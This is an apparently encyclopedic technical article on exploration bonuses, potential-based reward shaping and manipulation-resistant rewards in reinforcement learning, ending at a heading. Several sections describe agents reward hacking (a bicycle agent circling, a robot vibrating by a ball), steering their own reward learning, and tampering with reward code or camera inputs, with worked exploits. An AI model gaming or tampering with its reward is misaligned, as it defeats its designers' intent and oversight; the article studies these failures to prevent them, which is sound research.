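# Manipulation-resistant exploration bonuses and intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning

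## Exploration bonuses, shaping rewards and how agents exploit them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer decides what earns reward, such as winning a game or reaching a place on a map. When those events are rare, designers often give the agent extra rewards for visiting places it has not seen before or encountering things it cannot yet predict. These are usually called exploration bonuses or intrinsic rewards. They have helped agents learn tasks that the agents never learned without them, but some agents have learned to collect the bonus and neglect the task.

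Since the late 1990s, researchers have looked for conditions under which an added reward cannot change which behaviour is best. A designer can make the added rewards cancel out over a run, let them fade out, limit their total, take them back later or correct for them during training. With most of these methods, the agent can still influence individual added rewards but gains nothing in the end by doing so. This is a weaker property than preventing the agent from influencing them at all.

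### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so a γ close to 1 makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

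The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. An optimal policy maximizes expected return, and an agent can follow one by choosing the action with the largest optimal Q-value in each state.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Every move left or right gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the run. The best policy always moves right, so if γ is 0.99, the last position has a value of 100, the one before it −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98, and the two before that 96.02 and 94.06. Moving left from the last position has a Q-value of −1 + 0.99 × 98 = 96.02, compared with 100 for moving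 right.

### Why designers add bonuses

An agent that moves at random along four positions soon reaches the goal and gets a reward it can learn from, but in a large environment it may never reach the goal. Until it does, every run earns the same reward and so provides no information about which actions were good, a difficulty known as the problem of sparse rewards.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a bonus for surprising observations typically learned to reach it every time.

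The same researchers removed the task reward and trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents using the better of two feature sets scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on, while losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks surprise therefore has a reason to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. Burda and colleagues suspect that designers lay out games so that novelty and progress go together. In a few games, however, the curious agent did worse than random play.

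The task reward is the reward the designer cares about. A shaping reward is any reward the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning, and a bonus is a shaping reward that encourages exploration or learning. The agent trains on the composite return, the discounted sum Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + Fₜ), where Rₜ is the task reward at step t and Fₜ is the added reward, usually already multiplied by a small weight.

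Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, between them cover the bonuses in common use:

- Visit counts: the agent receives 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s. Where there are too many distinct states to tabulate, pseudo-counts estimate from a density model how familiar a state is.
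- Prediction error: a network f predicts features φ of the next observation x from the current observation and action a, and the bonus is the squared error ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖². The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is a well-known version. It obtains its features by training a network to work out which action the agent took between two observations, which favours the parts of the scene that the agent controls.
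- Random network distillation (RND): one network learns to reproduce the output of another network whose random weights never change, and the bonus is the remaining error, which tends to be large on unfamiliar observations.
- Information gain: the bonus is H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁), the fall in the entropy H (the amount of uncertainty) of the agent's belief b about how its environment works.
- Empowerment: the bonus is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that come later, which is high where its choices make a large difference to what happens.
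- Policy entropy: the bonus is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. It is high when the policy spreads its choices widely.

A reward in an MDP depends only on the current transition, but several exploration bonuses also depend on earlier experience. A visit-count bonus for entering a room, for example, depends on how often the agent has been there before, possibly in runs that ended long ago. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a bonus can depend on the whole history of training, so the task reward plus the bonus is in general not a valid MDP reward. Much of the theory addresses this problem.

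### The bicycle, the ball and the television

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

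Klassen's row of positions shows the same mistake on a small scale. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step to the right and leaves the 100 at the goal unchanged. A step right and a step back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 per round trip. Going straight to the goal earns 106 in total, so without discounting, an agent that shuttles for long enough earns more. At γ = 0.99, endless shuttling from the first position is worth about 51 and the direct route about 103, so the bonus does no harm. Once γ rises above roughly 0.995, shuttling forever is the best policy. Checking the bonus only at γ = 0.99 would therefore miss the problem.

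In another case from those years, a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Forbes and colleagues retell this case from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards that are not differences in potential between states, where a potential is a number assigned to each state.

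The bicycle and ball rewards were each designed by hand for one task. General-purpose bonuses fail in a different way, and the standard example is the noisy television. Suppose the bonus is the agent's surprise, measured as −log p, where p is the probability its model gave to what happened next. If the environment is truly random, even a perfect model leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome. A television with eight equally likely channels would give a bonus of log 8, about 2.1, at every button press, however long the agent had watched. Burda and colleagues note that surprise also persists without real randomness if the model is weak or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

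They put such a television into their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although given enough time the agents sometimes converged to collecting the task reward consistently. ICM's features should filter out noise that the agent does not control, but this agent could change the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's work of 1991. He proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since a model makes no progress on pure noise. Information gain resists noise for a related reason, because static soon stops changing what the agent believes. Despite many proposed remedies, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem.

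The noisy-TV problem can also occur without a television. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who encountered a version of it while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the noise came from bushes on screen. RND is less affected by noise, but its agents became noticeably risk-seeking after they had used up the easy bonuses. Reversing the sign, so that the agent is rewarded for accurate prediction, doesn't help either. Lidayan and colleagues cite work in which such a reward can leave an agent sitting in front of a blank wall.

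### Distraction during training and bad policies at the end

These failures can be temporary or lasting. An agent may watch television for a million steps and then solve the maze, which wastes computing time, or it may settle in front of the television for good and never complete the task. Lidayan and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for the lasting kind, in which the agent converges to behaviour that maximises the composite reward to the detriment of the real one. We use the term in that sense here.

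The bicycle reward fails this test when the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards, because circling then earns a higher composite return and more training would only make the agent better at circling. The maze with the television is harder to classify. Some agents recovered, so they were only distracted, but a finite training run cannot show whether the others were stuck or would have recovered later. In a small, finite environment, a visit-count bonus usually causes no more than distraction, because 1/√N(s) shrinks each time the agent returns to a state.

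Most guarantees in this field cover only the policy at convergence. A shaping reward is optimality-preserving if the best policies for the composite return are also best for the task return. An agent trained with such a reward may still spend a very long time on behavior that doesn't help with the task, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the learning algorithm gets stuck at a suboptimal policy.

A simpler approach is to reduce the weight on the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes and colleagues object that this can also remove much of the bonus's usefulness, and that in general it does not guarantee that the set of best policies stays the same. This approach also requires the designer to notice the bad behaviour.

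### How much bonuses change what agents do

Designers often don't check how a bonus changes an agent's behavior, and most experiments with bonuses report scores over time without describing what the agent did. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) recall that the developers of RND watched their agents play and found them lingering next to hazards, a habit the developers named "dancing with skulls". The 2025 study was designed to measure such changes in behavior.

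It used MiniGrid, a family of small grid mazes in which the agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 tiles and earns reward only on finishing, with more for finishing quickly. The researchers chose maps that an agent can usually learn without any bonus, so that they would have normal behaviour to compare with. They trained seven kinds of agent: one with no bonus, three with a bonus based on visit counts, policy entropy or ICM, and three with those same bonuses converted by Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a method designed to make any bonus optimality-preserving. They ran each kind ten times on each of five maps and tuned the weight on the bonus by hand for each method and map.

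Bonuses often raised the score. On DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must fetch a key to reach the goal, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs and averaged about 0.78, against a maximum of around 0.95. Agents with a visit-count bonus reached that maximum soonest. On the larger DoorKey-16x16, only the visit-count agents learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. On FourRooms, however, every agent with a bonus, except the one using policy entropy with GRM, earned less on average than the agent without one. The researchers think the bonus distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

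To compare behaviour, they ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten instances of a map and counted its visits to each tile. Policy divergence is the sum over tiles of the absolute difference between these counts and those of the no-bonus agent, divided by 5,000. It is 0 when the counts are identical and 2 when the agents have no visited tiles in common. Half the divergence is the share of steps spent in different places, so a divergence of 0.40 means the agents spent a fifth of their steps in different places.

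| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors-8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Policy entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The highest divergence, 0.99, came from the policy-entropy agent on RedBlueDoors, where the task is to open a red door and then a blue one. The agent learned to go to the red door and ignore the blue one. The same bonus produced a divergence of 0.77 on the empty map, but there its agent took a nearly perfect path, while the no-bonus agent sometimes wandered. A large divergence can therefore mean that the bonus helped or hurt. The study also doesn't report the divergence between two agents trained without a bonus, so part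 of every figure may be ordinary variation between runs.

GRM did not reliably bring behaviour back towards the baseline. It lowered the divergence in five of the twelve comparisons and raised it in seven. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues attribute this to short training, which is plausible, but they report the training length inconsistently. They give 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places, and their listed settings multiply out to 2.048 million. Whichever figure is right, GRM's guarantee covers only the best policies for the composite return, and many of these agents, including some with no bonus, had not found one when training stopped.

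## Five ways a policy can influence its own bonus

GRM and most other methods that preserve the best policy still let the agent collect bonuses, so whether such a method works depends on what the agent's behaviour can affect. It may affect a single bonus, the total over a run, the rule that sets the bonuses, the size of bonuses from earlier steps, or the equipment and code that compute them.

A corridor of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, is enough to tell these apart. The agent starts in square 3 and can move left, move right or stay where it is. Entering square 5, the exit, earns a task reward of 10 and ends the run. A screen beside square 1, visible only from that square, shows one of eight pictures at random at every step. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, and the run ends after 20 steps if the agent has not left. Without discounting, the best policy for the task is to move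 right twice, for a return of 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.

### Single payments and totals

Suppose the designer adds a fixed bonus of 1 for every step that ends in square 1. The agent controls whether it receives the bonus, because it can choose whether to be in that square. Any useful bonus gives the agent at least this much influence, because a bonus that no action could change would give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

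With this bonus the agent also controls the total. It can reach the screen at step 2, stay there until step 16 and still get to the exit at step 20. That earns 15 in bonuses and a task return of 8, for a composite return of 23, compared with 9.8 for walking straight out. Even an agent that never leaves the screen gets 17.

Now suppose the bonus for each step is the change in potential, and each square's potential is its number. A step to the right gives +1, a step to the left gives −1, and staying put gives 0. The agent controls each bonus as fully as before. But its bonuses total 2 whether it walks straight to the exit or visits the screen first (−2 on the way to the screen and +4 from there to the exit), because the steps to the screen and back cancel. The agent can still affect the total by not leaving. If time runs out while it is at the screen, its bonuses total −2. To prevent this,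 the designer has to give the potential the same value at the end of every run.

### Rules that change with experience, and payments that change later

Under a visit-count bonus of 1/√N, an agent's first run changes the bonuses available in its second. If the agent walks straight out in the first run, it earns 1 for square 4 and 1 for the exit. Repeating that walk in the second run earns only 0.71 for each, while turning left earns 1 for square 2 and 1 for square 1.

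Prediction error gives the agent a similar influence, because its behaviour supplies the data that train the predictor. Moves along the corridor are easy to predict, so their bonus falls towards zero as the agent repeats them, but the bonus at the screen stays high. If the program represents each picture as a list of eight numbers, a single 1 and seven 0s, the best possible prediction is 1/8 in every place, which leaves a squared error of (7/8)² + 7 × (1/8)² = 0.875. After long training, the agent earns almost nothing in the rest of the corridor and 0.875 for each step at the screen, which is nearly the fixed bonus for square 1 again. The agent can also keep the bonus on the right side high by never turning right, because the predictor then never improves there.

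Whether the rule has changed depends partly on how one describes it. Lidayan and colleagues treat the training history as an input to a fixed rule, so in their description the agent changes only the input. This makes it possible to prove results about counts and prediction errors with the same algebra as for fixed bonuses.

With an empowerment bonus, the agent can change the bonus for reaching a state by how it acts afterwards. Suppose the bonus for being in a square is the mutual information between the agent's next action and the square it reaches. If the agent chooses evenly among its three actions in square 3, the bonus there is log 3, about 1.1. If it always turns right, the bonus is zero because its action is certain. Some definitions instead use the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information, regardless of how the agent acts, so the bonus for square 3 is always log 3.

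This matters for schemes that deduct earlier bonuses at the end of a run, because a later action could change the size of the deduction. Forbes and colleagues therefore restrict their proof to "future-agnostic" bonuses, which later actions cannot affect, and name empowerment as the key exception.

| Bonus | Single payment | Total over a run | Rule | Earlier payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for a square | Yes | Yes | No | No |
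| Potential difference | Yes | Only through where the run ends | No | No |
| Visit count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empowerment under the agent's own policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a learned model computes it | Yes |

The table leaves out influence over the measurement or the code, because the formula for a bonus does not determine whether the agent has that influence. An agent that can reach the camera or the program can influence any of the five bonuses this way.

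### Steering what the reward will be

Researchers have also studied influence over the rule outside the work on bonuses. Designers who cannot write down a good task reward sometimes have the agent learn one, for example from people's answers or corrections. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may have an incentive to steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

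In their notation, a history h is the full sequence of actions and observations in a run. Once the run is complete, a learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The agent does not know its environment μ but has a prior ξ over possible environments.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history does no more than provide evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η over reward functions, given the environment, such that for every R and h

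P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The second property is weaker. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after history h. The process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the run, the expected value of e(h) at the end does not depend on the policy the agent follows from then on, and *riggable* otherwise. In an unriggable process, the agent may affect which reward function it ends up with in a particular case, but it cannot change this expected value.

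Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The policy determines what evidence the agent sees, but the agent cannot expect that evidence to move its beliefs about the environment in any particular direction. From a partial history h′, the expected final probability of R is therefore Σ_μ P(μ | h′, ξ) P(R | η, μ), which does not depend on the policy.

The example in the paper is a child choosing between two careers, with a reward function R_B for becoming a banker and R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so R_B always gives 10 and R_D always gives 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever reward function that parent names. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the parents would say:

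- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals which of two worlds the child is in.
- If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent says "banker" half the time. But it is influenceable. Take the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes R_B certain there and asking the father makes R_D certain, so the world alone does not settle the reward function.
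- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a reward function by picking a parent.

Now suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking her is worse under either reward function, since a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where another policy is certain to do better under every candidate reward function. Any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

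They also trained agents on a small grid with money north of the start, a stethoscope south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. An agent that had asked nobody gave each reward function a probability of one half, so going straight for the money was nominally worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, but only −0.1 by the correct reward function. When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 by the mother's standard. An unriggable process can therefore still go wrong, although the loss here comes from the experimenters' decision that the mother is right.

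In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps them is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

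A partial converse also holds. If the set of environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is, then every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history. The counterpart is a different process, however, and its reward functions can be odd. For the child facing four equally likely pairs of answers, one counterpart assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to the world where both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D to the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the two remaining worlds average to R_B, as before. Because the averages match, the best policies also match. A chess player with the counterpart process would still swap and lose on purpose, so the theorem does not make unriggable learning safe.

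These definitions extend to bonuses if we treat the bonus rule for the next run as what the agent learns. Visit counts are then riggable, because a run to the exit and a run to the screen lead to different bonuses in the next run. The fixed bonus for square 1 is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does changes the rule, but it still keeps the agent at the screen for most of the run. A bonus can have either problem, agent control over the rule or a bad best policy, without the other.

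Armstrong and colleagues give two ways to repair a learning process. In the first, the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have produced if a fixed default policy had been acting. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can write its own note, but it learns nothing from that about what people would have written. This repair makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the corridor, the bonus would count a default policy's visits instead of the agent's own, so the agent could no longer use it to find places it has not yet visited.

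The second repair leaves the agent's influence in place and corrects for it. After each action, the designer adds the average reward function from before the action and subtracts the average expected after it. In the example where the child knows both answers in advance, suppose the default is to ask the mother. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the correction adds R_B − R_D to R_D, which leaves R_B, so the choice of parent no longer changes the final reward function. This makes the process unriggable, but such corrections can give a candidate reward function a negative weight, which rewards the agent for doing badly on it.

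Both repairs require the designer to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable.

### Tampering with the measurement or the code

An agent at the noisy screen exploits a badly chosen bonus without altering the camera or the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward tampering" for interference with the process that produces the reward. It divides this into tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, and tampering with the function's inputs, such as putting a picture in front of the camera. An agent can sometimes gain access to the code through its ordinary controls. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a player can run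 arbitrary programs by making a particular sequence of moves.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two stored numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. The numbers start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, and a user corrects them if the agent walks past. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything.

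One remedy is for the agent to judge its future by its current reward function, so that a plan to rewrite the function brings no extra reward. The outcome depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. If it expects a new reward function to change them, it avoids the user, protects the faulty numbers and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function would guide every later action, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the numbers, and it gathers diamonds as intended. Both results depend on assumptions, including that the stored numbers affect the world only through the agent's actions.

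Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic rewards to future work, and the remedy only partly works for them. An agent that evaluated its future using today's visit counts would have no reason to manipulate the counts. But it would also plan as if a new square would keep yielding a bonus of 1 at every step, because the bonus falls only as the counts rise, and the agent treats them as fixed.

Input tampering needs other remedies. In a variant of the example, the agent can tape fake diamonds over parts of its camera's view, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the full history or on the agent's own beliefs about the world, although someone still has to design a function that computes the reward correctly from either one. An agent that shares a camera with the reward function has some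 reason to keep it clear, since it needs the information, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

### Why a proof about the formula does not cover tampering

In the earlier corridor example with the potential difference, the agent can inflate its bonus if the program looks up both potentials in a table after every step and a bug lets the agent spend a step switching the entry for square 2 between 2 and 0. Starting from square 3, the agent steps left and earns 2 − 3 = −1. It switches the entry to 0, which earns nothing because it has not moved. Then it steps back to square 3, earns 3 − 0 = 3, and switches the entry back to 2. Each four-step lap earns 2 in bonuses and loses 0.4 for the steps taken. After four laps and a walk to the exit, the composite return is 18.2, compared with 11.8 for walking straight out.

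The proof that potential differences cancel is correct, but it applies to a sum in which every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the program no longer computes that sum. Storing the number the program last added and subtracting exactly that number at the next step would fix this. Switching the entry to 0 would then reduce the total reward by 2, and the lap would add nothing overall. But an agent that can change the table may also be able to change the stored number, or write a large reward straight into memory.

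Guarantees for visit counts fail in a similar way. An agent normally receives a total bonus of about 18.6 for its first hundred visits to a square. If the agent can hold a new picture in front of the camera at every visit, the program counts a hundred different places and gives a total bonus of 100.

The same problem affects the task reward. The guarantee behind an optimality-preserving bonus assumes that the program computes the task reward as the designer specified. If the agent can falsify the signal that it has reached the exit, even a perfectly designed bonus preserves the incentive to do so.

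### Removing influence or making it worthless

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, meaning a goal it pursues for the sake of reward, if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. A designer can therefore take away the ability by isolating or encrypting the reward process, though Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold against increasingly capable agents. The designer can also take away the benefit by having the agent judge future outcomes with the present reward function.

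The conditions for safe bonuses mostly remove the agent's benefit from influencing its bonus. When the bonus is a potential difference, the agent still controls the bonus at every step, but the bonuses cancel when summed. If the potential depends on the whole history, the agent can also change counts and predictors, but the effects of those changes cancel in the same sum. Methods such as GRM give the agent a bonus and later subtract it, and methods that correct the agent's value estimates during training cancel the bonus's effect on its choice of action.

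Other conditions limit the benefit. When a potential can only rise and has a ceiling, the agent can raise it no further than that ceiling. With information gain, the agent can choose what to learn and when, but it cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. With a bonus that fades with visits, the agent controls how quickly it uses the bonus up.

Only a bonus whose weight fades to zero on a fixed schedule eventually removes the agent's influence over it. Until the weight reaches zero, the agent can affect each bonus it receives and the total. After that, none of its actions can earn a bonus, provided it cannot alter the schedule.

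## Shaping rewards that cancel out: potential-based shaping

In the corridor, rewards equal to the change in potential cancelled out whichever way the agent walked. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such rewards leaves the best policy unchanged in any MDP, and that no other kind of added reward does so in every MDP.

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

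F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem states that a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for the task reward R alone. The designer can choose Φ freely and needs to know nothing about how the environment works. If γ is 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state in which no more reward is available.

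### A loop with an exit

Three states A, B and C form a loop, and the agent can only move from A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or out. Leaving earns a task reward of 5 and ends the run. No other step earns task reward, and γ is 0.9. From A, the best policy is to leave as soon as possible, which gives a task return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

Suppose the designer adds 1 for each step that brings the agent closer to the exit and nothing for the step from C back to A, as in the bicycle experiment. One lap then earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and each later lap is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times the one before, so circling forever earns 1.9/(1 − 0.729), about 7.01. Leaving at the first chance earns 1.9 + 4.05 = 5.95, so the policy with the highest composite return never leaves the loop.

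Now let the potentials be 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 once the agent has left.

| Step | Plain progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| C to exit | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

A lap earns a total shaping reward of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, and so does the route to the exit. Circling is therefore worth 0 and leaving is worth 4.05, as in the original task. The agent still gets a positive reward for each of the first two steps, so it has some guidance before it first finds the exit.

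Leaving out the γ in front of Φ(s′) can change which policy is best. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the three steps of a lap earn 1, 1 and −2. These add up to zero without discounting, but at γ = 0.9 the deduction counts for less because it comes last, so a lap earns 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28. Circling forever is then worth about 1.03. Leaving is still better when the exit reward is 5, but if that reward were only 0.5, leaving would be worth 0.28 + 0.405 = 0.685 and circling would be better.

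### Why the best policy stays the same

Take any run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same power of γ, so it cancels. If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

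The same sum can begin at any state the agent reaches later. For every policy π,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-function for the composite return and Q the one for the task. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action is also the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies survive too. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best composite return from some state also falls 0.1 short of the best task return from there.

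Klassen's slides prove the theorem from the Bellman equation, without following a whole run. The optimal Q-function satisfies Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], where E is the average over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution.

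*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative forces in physics, such as gravity. The work a hiker does against gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends, and a hiker who returns to the same place has gained no height. The agent's actions still influence each shaping reward, just as the hiker's choice of steps affects each change in height.

### Which potential to choose

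Any bounded potential preserves the best policy in a task that never ends, but some potentials make that policy much easier to find. Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the optimal value function V\*. If the estimate were exact, the best action in every state would have a composite Q-value of 0 and every worse action would have a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

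In Klassen's row of four positions, the optimal values were 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100. With this potential, stepping from the last position into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0, while stepping left from the last position earns −1 + 0.99 × 98 − 100 = −3.98. The two actions also differed in value by 3.98 before shaping, but without the shaping reward, an agent has to learn the value of the third position before it can detect the difference.

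Designers rarely know V\*, so Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates. On a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, each step gave a reward of -1, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to the negative of the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that potential. In a second task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping made the agent learn to reach the series of goals faster.

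### Why no other form is safe in every environment

The second half of the theorem applies when the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities. If F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for the same states and actions there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which F changes the best policy. Ng and colleagues proved this by constructing such environments, and the argument below follows their approach for γ < 1.

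First suppose that F gives different rewards for two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. Then we can build an environment where both actions make that move with certainty and the action with the lower F earns a task reward of half the difference in F. That action is better for the task, but the other has the higher composite return.

Otherwise F depends only on s and s′. Pick any state z and let D(s) be the total discounted shaping reward for jumping from s to z and staying there forever. Use Φ(s) = −D(s) as a candidate potential. Since F is not potential-based, there must be two states x and y for which the candidate gives the wrong answer, so that

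Δ = F(x, y) − γΦ(y) + Φ(x)

is not zero. Now build an environment where an agent in x can go straight to z or go through y. The direct route earns D(x) in shaping rewards and the detour earns F(x, y) + γD(y). By the definition of Φ, the detour earns exactly Δ more. If Δ is positive, attach a task reward of Δ/2 to the direct route and none to anything else. The direct route is then better for the task by Δ/2 and worse for the composite return by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same reward, without its sign, goes on the step from x to y.

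For the plain progress bonus in the loop, z can be the state of having left. The bonus for leaving is 0, so D and the candidate potential are 0 everywhere. That potential implies Δ = 0 for the step from A to B, but the actual value is 1. Suppose the agent can leave directly from A for a task reward of 0.5, or go to B and leave from there for no task reward. With the bonus, the detour through B totals 1 and leaving directly totals 0.5, so the agent would prefer the detour even though it earns no task reward.

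The plain progress bonus is harmless in some tasks. If the exit in the original loop gave a reward of 10 instead of 5, leaving would return 1.9 + 8.1 = 10, more than the 7.01 for circling, and the best policy would be the same with or without the bonus. A designer who knows the environment has more options. For example, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a shaping reward does not alter the policy if its average over next states is the same constant for every state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

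Most designers know something about their environment, but not the full transition probabilities. In a grid world, for example, the designer knows that the jumps from any state to z used in the construction above are impossible. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping often remains the only safe form even then. They describe the designer's knowledge as a list of the transitions that may be possible. Their result holds if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the list allows a different action to lead to each, so that the agent can choose between them in some environment consistent with the list. A designer who knows the layout of a grid but not where its walls are, or how reliably the agent moves, can meet this condition. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

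### Potentials that grow without limit

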